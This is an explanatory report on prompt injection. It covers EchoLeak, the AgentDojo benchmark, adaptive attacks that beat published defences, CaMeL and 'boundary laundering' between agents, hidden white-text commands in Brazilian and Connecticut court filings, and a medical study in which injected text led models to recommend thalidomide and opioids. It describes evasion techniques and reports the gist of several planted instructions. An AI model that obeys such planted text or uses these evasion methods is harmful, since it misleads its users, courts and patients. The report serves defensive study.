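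### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison calls the conditions for such a theft the "lethal trifecta". The system must have access to private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and have some way to send data out. In EchoLeak these were the employee's files, the email and the image.

Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft. A chatbot that knows only the hospital's opening hours has nothing to leak. An assistant that reads only what hospital staff have written won't encounter an outsider's instructions unless a staff member has copied them in. One that can't send messages, load images or show links has no obvious way to pass data on. But a doctor wants help with confidential records, letters from other clinics and replies to those clinics, which requires all three.

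Blocking the routes by which data can leave often inconveniences the user least, but the developer first has to find every route. Microsoft had not meant the Teams service to carry patients' data to strangers. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft has since begun to strip images and the overlooked kind of link from outside text, and has reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside communications. These changes make a leak harder but don't make the model better at telling data from instructions. With outside communications excluded, Copilot may also miss something useful in an outside email.

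The three conditions apply to data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete a file or pay a false bill needs only untrusted text and a tool that can take that action, not private data or a hidden route to a server.

### AgentDojo's simulated offices

To measure such attacks, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces where agents use tools on invented data. They wrote ordinary tasks for a user to request and goals for an attacker. The attacker's instructions sit where an outsider could realistically put them, such as in an email or on a web page. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same workplace:

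| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a messaging service | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. When the agent has finished, a short program checks whether it paid the bill and where the money went. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

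AgentDojo measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those combinations in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that refuses to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two measures.

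In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and a detector lowered that rate to 8%. More capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *CapLite* (2026) reports tests of eight small models with a simple defence that repeats the user's request. Attacks succeeded in 969 of 7,432 attempts, or 13.0%. The agents completed 47.6% of the tasks when not attacked and 40.3% when attacked. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models of varying ability. Without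 a special defence, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time. The two tests differ too much for the similarity between these figures to be meaningful, but both success rates are far too high for an agent that handles strangers' emails every day.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The AgentDojo paper warned that a fixed set of attacks would soon be inadequate, because people can easily build a defence that stops only those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

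Their automated attacks all work in roughly the same way. A program proposes malicious texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to write new ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the best texts. In another, the attacking model is trained on its successes and failures. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

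Ten of the twelve defences dealt with prompt injection. The results for eight of them were:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
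| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three detectors that look for injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A similar detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The other two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed, as did the two defences against jailbreaks.

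Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because they tested each one under its original conditions. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the confidence score. A real attacker who emails a hospital gets much less feedback. The results are still strong evidence that the original tests were a poor measure of how well the defences resist a determined attacker.

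### Training a model to rank its instructions

MetaSecAlign and StruQ are attempts to solve the problem by training the model itself. Developers train the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction, and reward it for ignoring that instruction and carrying out the user's request. Over many examples, the model should learn to rank instructions by source.

Most of the successful attacks on these defences imitated a system prompt. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's role more by its style than by its markers. A model may therefore treat an email that sounds like a system prompt as if it were one.

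Another common trick defeats sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as something that must happen before the user's task, such as a required check. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the model treats the malicious task as part of carrying out that request.

### Detectors

A detector checks the incoming text separately and blocks whatever looks like an injection. It's easy to add because the main model stays the same, and Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unskilled attackers. Microsoft's classifier was such a detector, and the EchoLeak email got past it because, like many of the texts in the experiment, it didn't look like an attack. One of those texts was written as a note about a company policy that required deleting a temporary file whenever someone moved a meeting. A detector that blocked such notes would also block many real ones.

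A detector that catches nearly every malicious email can still let an attack through at an organisation with many inboxes. If it stops 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 500 differently worded ones to the hospital's staff, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. A security team might notice the flood of blocked emails, but each attempt takes the attacker almost no effort.

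MELON tries to detect injections by running the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the data. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that applied only in the normal run, so the check missed them.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less help. It doesn't know which defence it faces or what the user will ask, and it learns only whether an attack worked. It also has to plant one text that works on many different requests, as the sender of an email would. The score of a text x is

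S(x) = number of user requests on which x achieves the attacker's goal

If ten doctors ask ten different questions and the assistant follows the email's instructions three times, the score is 3. A language model uses the scores so far to guess what kind of defence is active, then writes a new text. It repeats this a few times.

That was enough to beat several defences. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, PIGuard blocked every standard attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. The figure was 71% in Nasr and colleagues' test, probably because the attacker was stronger and the setup differed in other ways. Of the five defences that stopped all or nearly all of the standard attacks, only Progent also held against the adapted ones. Progent derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and checks every action against it, rather than trying to recognise injections.

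### Asking a person first

Many companies have the agent ask for permission before it does anything serious, such as sending a file outside the organisation. This would stop the white-on-white instruction in the referral letter if the doctor read the request carefully and noticed the strange address.

But suppose the assistant asks a doctor for approval 200 times a week, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The doctor would see a malicious request about once a year, after approving thousands of good ones. The malicious request may also look reasonable, because if an injection has led the model to treat a new recipient as a required step, the request may describe it that way.

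Approval also works only for steps that the designer recognized as actions. In EchoLeak, Copilot wrote an answer and the doctor's computer loaded a picture, and neither step would normally trigger a request for permission. Approval is therefore most useful for rare, serious actions, where the person has time to check the recipient and the content.

### CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the plan

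In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans the work and never reads untrusted text and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues turned this idea into a full system, CaMeL, in *Defeating prompt injections by design*.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to a colleague, Dr Patel. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program, in effect:

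```
letter = read_file("referral letter")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this", letter)
send_message("Dr Patel", summary)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program line by line. The reading model gets the letter, including the hidden order to send the patient's file to an outside address. It may obey, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. This may make Dr Patel's summary very strange, but the file isn't sent because no line of the program sends a file to anyone else.

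Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee holds whether or not a model recognises the attack. The other defences relied on such recognition, and the adaptive attackers exploited that weakness.

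A fixed plan doesn't make the data in it safe. If the doctor asks the assistant to send the patient's file to the address in the letter, an attacker who wrote the letter can choose the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for where it came from and one for who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's rules and allows or blocks the call. A rule could forbid sending a patient's file to anyone who isn't on the file's list of permitted readers.

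The same rule would block a legitimate letter from a clinic that isn't on the list yet. The software can't verify from the letter whether the clinic is real, so the hospital must either block some useful work or accept some risk.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

A plan offers less protection when the user leaves more of the request to the text. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three kinds. In a fully specified request, the user names the action and its details, such as sending a summary to Dr Patel. In the second kind, the user names the action but takes a detail from the text, such as the address in the letter. In the most open kind, the user says something like "do what this letter asks". Attacks were much more successful on open requests than on the other two kinds. Many defences that restrict an agent's actions need a clear request, but people often use agents to avoid spelling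 everything out.

When a user asks for the instructions in a letter to be followed, CaMeL's planning model can hardly write a fixed plan, because it isn't allowed to read the letter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on a task of this kind without its data rules. The planning model wrote a loop that took each instruction in a file and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed, but it let the file's author choose the actions, and two attacks succeeded.

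In the reruns, attacks in one category succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on the model MiMo-v2.5 when the data rules were off. Turning the rules on stopped every attack but made the agents far less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents a competing system, RANDORI, with nearly perfect security and no such loss, so RANDORI's makers had some interest in finding a large loss of usefulness in CaMeL.

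Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss of usefulness. In their tests with teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and their own extended version was only modestly less useful with the strongest models. But they ran CaMeL without any data rules, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Fixing the plan seems to reduce usefulness fairly little with a capable model, while strict data rules can reduce it greatly. A hospital would need at least some of those rules, since many of its tasks take names and addresses from letters.

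CaMeL also can't correct false data. If the attacker's letter gives the wrong dose, the summary will probably repeat it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models were more likely to trust a wrong answer if the text attributed it to a tool, even without any instruction in the text.

### When one agent gives orders to another

Many companies now use a main agent that splits a job among specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

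The researchers asked a main agent to send a colleague called Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent could search the applicant database, and another could send emails and Slack messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The database agent returned the applicant data, including the planted instruction, and the main agent stored it without showing it to its planning model. CaMeL had worked up to this point. Then the main agent put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its planning model trusted all of it and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie on Slack and also emailed it to the attacker.

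The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any such team of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if one of its tools returns untrusted data. The 0.2% average in their broader tests is therefore no guarantee that a particular team is safe, because an attacker can target the point where one agent writes to another.

The multi-CaMeL defense resembles the fix for SQL injection. An agent sends its instructions through one channel and the data through another, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. No attack succeeded in its developers' tests. The defense works because the software tracks where each piece of data came from, which can't be determined from the plain text of a message.

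### Injections outside the laboratory

People already hide instructions in material that an AI system may read. In 2025 Nikkei Asia found academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The New York Times reported that job applicants were trying similar tricks in their CVs. Hidden instructions have also turned up in court filings, and researchers have tried them in simulated medical consultations.

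In most of these cases the author wanted a better assessment, and the system had no tools that could do worse damage. Attackers can reach many more people through web search. The Guardian showed in December 2024 that invisible text on a page could make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product positively despite negative reviews on the same page. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used instructions in a document to plant false entries in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, where they could influence later conversations. Google considered the risk low because the user had to take part and would see a notice that the memory had changed.

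Peters-Gill and colleagues note that by 2026 other researchers had documented injections on public web pages and elsewhere online. This matters most for agents that browse the web or write code, because much of their ordinary work involves untrusted text, such as strangers' web pages, code, comments and bug reports. Finding an injection doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. But a successful theft could also go unnoticed, as the broken image in EchoLeak would have, so the number of known victims is a poor measure of how common such attacks are.

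### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of Binance's AI tools played a part. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September, they approached another engineer who was looking for a job, held several rounds of fake interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware.

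On 20 October they used the infected computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

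Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element. He says of the other steps that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post).

Neither account calls this prompt injection or explains what the attackers told the tool. They may have planted text for it to read. But they already controlled an employee's computer, so they may simply have given the tool orders as that employee. That would not be prompt injection under the definition used here, because the tool would not have mistaken data for an instruction. Neither a detector for planted text nor CaMeL's separation of plan and data would have stopped such an order, because it would have come through the trusted channel. Tighter limits on what the tool could reach from one engineer's computer might have helped in either case.

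## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026 two courts, one in Parauapebas in northern Brazil and one in Connecticut, punished people who had filed papers containing hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background, for any AI system that processed them. The Brazilian lawyers wanted the AI to write a weak reply to their client's claim, and the Connecticut plaintiff wanted it to agree with a motion. Nobody has shown that either instruction influenced a decision.

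### The labour claim in Parauapebas

A worker claimed R$842,500.87 in overtime, severance and other payments. Lerer reports in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing. The worker's lawyers had hidden a line in the petition, in capitals and with its first word misspelled. It instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever its user had asked for.

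In Brazil, the defendant contests the petition, so the line was probably aimed mainly at the opposing lawyer. Macia (2026) writes in *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições* that lawyers increasingly upload their opponents' arguments and ask a model for a rebuttal. A lawyer who did that in this case and trusted the result might have left the worker's evidence undisputed. The court thought the line could also bias a draft judgment.

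On 12 May, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the two lawyers about R$84,250 ($16,000), or 10% of the claim's value, and held them jointly liable for it. He also notified the state bar. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin quotes the ruling at length and notes that the worker still won part of the claim because the defendant had defaulted.

Accounts differ on whether the court or Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings, found the hidden line. In *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, Zeller works from a translation of the ruling and credits Galileu with identifying the white text. Zeller also cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu too. Sagin writes instead that the court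 noticed formal anomalies in the document, and that, judging by their public documentation, court systems generally have no automatic filter for hidden text. Both Galileu and the court may have played a part, since somebody had to change the font colour to make the line visible. White type is the simplest way to hide text, so catching it would be little evidence that Galileu could catch subtler methods.

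Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that the lawyers publicly disagreed with the fine and said they had meant to protect their client from AI. The wording of the line doesn't fit that explanation well, because it was a request for a worse reply from the other side, and nothing in it would have stopped a model from misrepresenting the worker's case. Neither Tavares nor Macia mentions an appeal.

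### One file, two texts

A PDF stores characters together with formatting such as their position, size and colour. Screens and printers apply this formatting, so white letters are invisible on a white page. Most AI systems extract the characters and ignore the formatting, so the hidden line reaches the model as ordinary text, and the model may follow it for the same reasons that Copilot could follow instructions in an email.

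Scanned documents also have two versions, a picture of the page that the reader sees and a layer of text behind it that the computer uses. Character-recognition software produces this text to make the document searchable. Before these cases, Judge Schlegel warned in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that a court's software might process one document while the judge reads another. TRT-7, a Brazilian labour court, lists attachments, comments, images and file metadata as other places where an instruction can be hidden.

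By 2023, Brazil's national database of court records, Codex, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text, according to Sagin. Plain text has no colour, so a hidden line looks the same there as the rest of the petition. Any model that uses the database can therefore read the line, but an auditor can also search for it easily.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025 over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. Some citations spell his name "Elliot", but 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, which quotes his emails, uses "Elliott".

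*In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) reports that Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" on 24 July 2026. The file contained instructions in white three-point type that told any AI model to make its output agree with the filing and to treat a clerk's earlier denial as an error to correct in Elliott's favour.

Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. White text, which leaves no ink on the page, had filled the space. Spader found the text and ordered Elliott to explain it. Elliott hid text again even though Spader had specifically warned against it. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed another document, whose hidden text was a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip.

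On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now submit printed documents. The lawsuit continues. Spader called the sanction "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct" (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). American courts give people without lawyers some latitude, but Spader held that this covers their lack of legal training, not misuse of the process. The sanction appears to be the first that an American court has imposed for a prompt injection. The August accounts by Berman and Ward mention no appeal.

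Elliott told 404 Media that the sanction was unfair and might not work, because court staff may scan a paper filing and light-grey text could still appear in the scan. That may be true of grey text, but a printer leaves white text off the page, so the method Elliott used no longer works.

### Private messages and the duty of candour

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side discusses a case with the judge in the other's absence, which is normally prohibited. A filing goes to the court and the opponent, and both assume they can see everything the filer wrote. The opponent can't answer a hidden message to a tool that the judge may rely on. Spader likened such a message to an automated agent sent to talk secretly to a juror. Elliott could have written openly about the court's possible use of AI, and Spader took the concealment as evidence of a malicious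 purpose.

The comparison isn't exact, because the defendant received the same file as the court and could have found the text by checking it. It fits the Parauapebas case even less well, because that line was probably meant mainly for the opponent's software. The general duty to act honestly and in good faith covers both cases more easily, and the Brazilian judge based the fine on that duty.

Connecticut had updated its court rules in June 2026, and anyone who signs a filing now certifies that they have checked any citations and evidence from generative AI. Spader pointed out that this rule deals with false output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader therefore relied on the older duties of good faith and candour, and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. An advisory note from the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG (2026), similarly distinguishes filing a citation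 that a model made up, which it treats as negligence, from hiding a prompt, which it treats as deliberate fraud.

Spader wrote that his court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. He still punished the attempt, reasoning that a concealed falsehood is improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it. Elliott also couldn't know which tools other readers of the file, including the defendant's lawyers, would use. The Parauapebas judge had reached the same conclusion in May, holding that the offence is complete as soon as someone files a document containing the command.

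There is also a practical argument for this rule. If punishment required proof of an effect, a court would have to work out what a model would have written without the hidden line, and a filer would go unpunished whenever the intended reader did not use AI. A lack of harm can still reduce the penalty. The Brazilian code allows a fine of up to 20% of a claim's value, and the judge set it at half the maximum, partly because the defendant had filed no reply that the hidden line could have weakened.

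The same code normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar. The judge did not apply this protection because it exists to keep lawyers independent when they represent a client, and he considered the hidden command sabotage. He didn't make the worker pay, since the lawyers alone had written the petition.

Spader did not object to AI in general. He supported his own decision by citing a Brazilian decision on prompt injection, which he translated with Google's Gemini. If that was the Parauapebas ruling, which quotes the hidden command in full, Gemini must have processed the command.

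### Was it an audit?

Elliott told the court that the instructions were a citizen's audit of its AI systems. Some of the court's orders contained only the word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reviewing the pleadings. Elliott said that the copy in a second filing was a pasting mistake and that the later messages were jokes. Spader didn't believe the explanation.

In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the text, and that if it did, the AI would encounter the instruction and so confirm that it had processed the document. The first claim was wrong, because a person found the text in a court that used no AI for this purpose.

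The second part has a flaw that would have spoiled the audit even if nobody had noticed the text. An AI that obeyed would have produced an ordinary-looking argument for granting the motion, and Elliott had no way to tell that from a judge's honest agreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the court uses AI, and that it grants 5% of such motions on their merits. Suppose also that, if it does use AI, the hidden instruction turns one in twenty of the other rulings in the plaintiff's favour. Then

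P(denied | no AI) = 0.95

P(denied | AI) = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

A denial would lower the estimated probability that the court uses AI from 50% to only about 49%. Granting the motion would raise it to about 66%, but would also give Elliott an undeserved ruling. An honest tester would have asked for a harmless sign that a judge was unlikely to produce by chance, recorded the plan beforehand, and told both the court and the defendant afterwards.

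The later messages slightly support Elliott's account because they contained no instructions to an AI. Even Spader accepted that they weren't attempts to influence a decision. But Elliott hid them after being warned, which is hard to reconcile with a careful audit.

The question was reasonable because American courts take varied approaches to AI and don't always make them public, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. In Brazil, a judge can use generative AI to write a decision without telling the parties, though the court's internal system must record its use (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

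### More hidden text in Brazil

Other Brazilian courts have found similar text, in filings that asked for different things:

| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Who found it | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas, Pará | A weak reply that leaves the documents unchallenged | Galileu or the judge | About R$84,250 |
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | Summaries that favour the plaintiff over a bank | The bank's lawyers | About R$8,100 |
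| São Paulo state courts | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons for the defendant | The court, using AI tools | Ten minimum wages, about R$16,200 |
| Supreme Court, Brasília | Agreement with an appeal | The court's technology office | R$3,242, by the votes of two justices |

The sizes of the fines are a poor guide to how serious each judge thought the offence was, because the courts calculated them differently. The Parauapebas fine was a percentage of a large claim, while those in São Paulo and at the Supreme Court were multiples of the minimum wage. Accounts of the Ibirité case disagree about whom the judge fined. Tavares reports that it was the lawyer, and Macia that it was the client.

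The hidden text at Brazil's Supreme Court ran to more than 400 words and appeared twice in one document. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) describes it as a set of arguments for the appeal and a suggested outcome. The lawyer admitted hiding it and said the reason was distress that lower courts hadn't considered the issue. Most of the text would have been legal if it had been visible. It could also have worked without a model mistaking data for an instruction. A model trained to ignore instructions in a file would still have used the arguments, because a summary is supposed to include them.

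A week later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for commands aimed at the court's AI systems (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026). In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). In July, the state bar suspended two lawyers while it investigated hidden commands.

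By November another high court, the Superior Court of Justice, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). The total is probably higher, since the count includes only what the court detected. Fewer people may have intended to cheat than there were filings, because a hidden line in a shared template could end up in petitions whose signatories know nothing about it. In the São Paulo case, the lawyer's firm said it was still looking for the origin of the text because many people help to write its documents.

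### Whether the instructions would have worked

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion. When the journalists asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

This is weak evidence that such text is harmless. The journalists reported only one try, and no result for a copy without the hidden text. ChatGPT gave its explanation after a question that mentioned prompt injection, so it may not describe how the model reached its decision. Asking for a decision also tests something different from asking for a summary, where a hidden instruction could succeed just by getting the model to leave out the other side's best argument.

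A controlled test would give a model many filings, each with and without the hidden text, and compare the results:

effect = share of favourable rulings with the text − share without it

Suppose a model grants 30% of the clean motions and 36% of the altered ones. Researchers would need nearly 500 separate rulings on each version for that difference to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. They would also need to test several models and ask lawyers to check the summaries for omissions. AgentDojo can't be used to settle this question because it doesn't measure whether a summary is fair.

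### Contracts, evidence and privileged files

Lawyers use AI on many documents that never come before a judge. Spader warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector", including witness statements, expert reports and documents that an opponent must hand over before trial.

Suppose the invented hospital is negotiating with a drug supplier, and its lawyers ask an assistant to list the risks in the supplier's draft contract. A hidden line in the draft could instruct the assistant to call the liability clause standard. If the hospital then signed, it might have trouble getting out of the contract, because it could have read the visible text itself.

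Now suppose a patient sues a company that supplied the hospital's software. The company hands over 100,000 documents, and the patient's lawyers use a model to pick out the relevant ones. It marks 90,000 as irrelevant, 20 of them only because they contain a hidden instruction. If the lawyers check a random 500 of the rejected documents, the chance that they see even one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 20 / 90,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

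Random checks are useful for finding a model's ordinary mistakes, which may be spread over thousands of documents, but they are much less likely to catch an opponent who has hidden instructions in only a few.

Prompt injection could also expose confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, which the law usually lets a client keep from the other side under a protection called privilege. If a firm's AI assistant can open these files, reads an opponent's document and can send messages or load links, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. An injection could also trick a model that sorts the firm's own documents before disclosure into marking a privileged letter as safe to hand over. Neither court faced these situations, but both rulings would support punishing a party who tried this in a document filed with the court.

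### What courts and law firms check

The simplest check for hidden text takes a few seconds. Sagin advises lawyers to copy all the text in a PDF and paste it into a plain text editor, where white or tiny letters become visible. Alston Privacy, a law blog, recommends the same check for any outside document, including those from business partners. Holland & Hart also recommends checking the file's styles, metadata and text layers, and suggests that firms inspect their own filings.

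With thousands of documents, software has to make the comparison. It can turn each page into a picture of what a person would see, run character recognition on it, and flag any words that appear only in the extracted text. Some of these will have innocent causes, such as scanning errors or leftovers from a template, so a person has to check them. A court could also give the model only the text recognised from the picture. White text would then not reach the model, but recognition errors and faint grey text might.

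Sagin also suggests telling the model to treat the document only as material to analyse and to ignore any commands in it. This takes little effort and may stop a crude injection, but it shouldn't be the only protection, because similar defences failed against the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried.

On 9 June, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, approved guidance on hidden commands. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) proposes measures for preventing, detecting and responding to them, and for auditing the courts' AI tools. The state court of Rondônia had issued its own note in 2025, with advice to keep detailed logs, test systems for weaknesses and convert documents to plain text. Conversion lets a person see a hidden command, but if nobody reads the plain text, the command still reaches the model.

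Brazilian rules also require a judge to review whatever an AI tool produces. This works best if the judge also reads the original filing, since a judge can't tell from a summary what the model left out. If someone discovers hidden text after a ruling, the court can check its internal log to see whether the judge used AI to write the ruling. Sagin thinks proof of significant manipulation could make it possible to annul the decision.

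## Injected instructions in simulated medical consultations

The court cases don't show how often injected text changes a model's answer, but medical researchers have measured this in simulated consultations. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues had three commercial models advise invented patients with and without injected text. With the injected text, the models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 consultations (94.4%).

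The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and cheap to run. Each consultation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for a treatment, and the model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice.

The researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. In some scenarios the text used details of the patient's case to make a product seem suitable. In the most dangerous ones it cited invented studies or guidelines and credited them to reputable sources. An injection succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. The researchers ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with the injection and three times without it, which makes 216 consultations. Five clinicians sorted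 the scenarios by harm:

| Harm level | What the injection promoted |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy |
| High | Red ginseng during cancer treatment or for rectal bleeding; oxycodone, an opioid, for a severe cough with or without fever |
| Extremely high | Oxycodone for a tension headache or toothache; meperidine, another opioid, for a patient on an antidepressant that makes it toxic; thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy; methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy |

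Thalidomide and methotrexate can cause severe birth defects, and pregnant women must not take thalidomide at all.

Without an injection, the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of 108 consultations. With one, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave unsafe advice in all 36 consultations, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. Claude refused three times for thalidomide and three times for opioids to treat a cough or flu. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 trials at the highest harm level, or 91.7%, but it lists five scenarios at that level, which would make 45 trials. Classifying the refusals by that list gives a rate of 42 of 45, or 93.3%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

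The result is less precise than the number of trials suggests. The trials covered only 36 combinations of model and scenario, and the injection succeeded on all three tries in 33 of them. Repeating a combination provides little evidence about other patients or wordings.

After the patient asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 consultations (69.4%). Out of 36 consultations each, Gemini did so in 31, GPT-4o-mini in 30 and Claude in 14. The ginseng advice persisted most often, in 41 of 45 consultations, and the opioid advice persisted in 18 of 36. The injection doesn't explain all of the opioid cases, because the models also repeated mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 consultations without an injection.

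In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with the hidden text in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. No model recommended it without the injection. This is good evidence that the attack could work on these models, but five runs per model are too few to estimate its success rate well. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%.

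### Who could change a patient's message

In the flagship test, code that simulated a compromised browser added the hidden text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension, a plug-in or other software between the patient and the model could do the same. The patient would see only their own words on the screen.

Unlike the EchoLeak email, the injected text arrives inside the user's message. Models are supposed to take instructions from that message, so even CaMeL would treat the text as trusted. The app's developer therefore has to secure the route between patient and model.

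An attacker with this much control may not need the model, since an extension that can rewrite an outgoing message can often rewrite the answer on the screen too. But with injection, the model adapts the false advice to the patient and defends it when the patient asks questions. A dishonest ginseng seller would have a clearer motive than someone who wanted pregnant women to take thalidomide, and patients can buy ginseng without a prescription.

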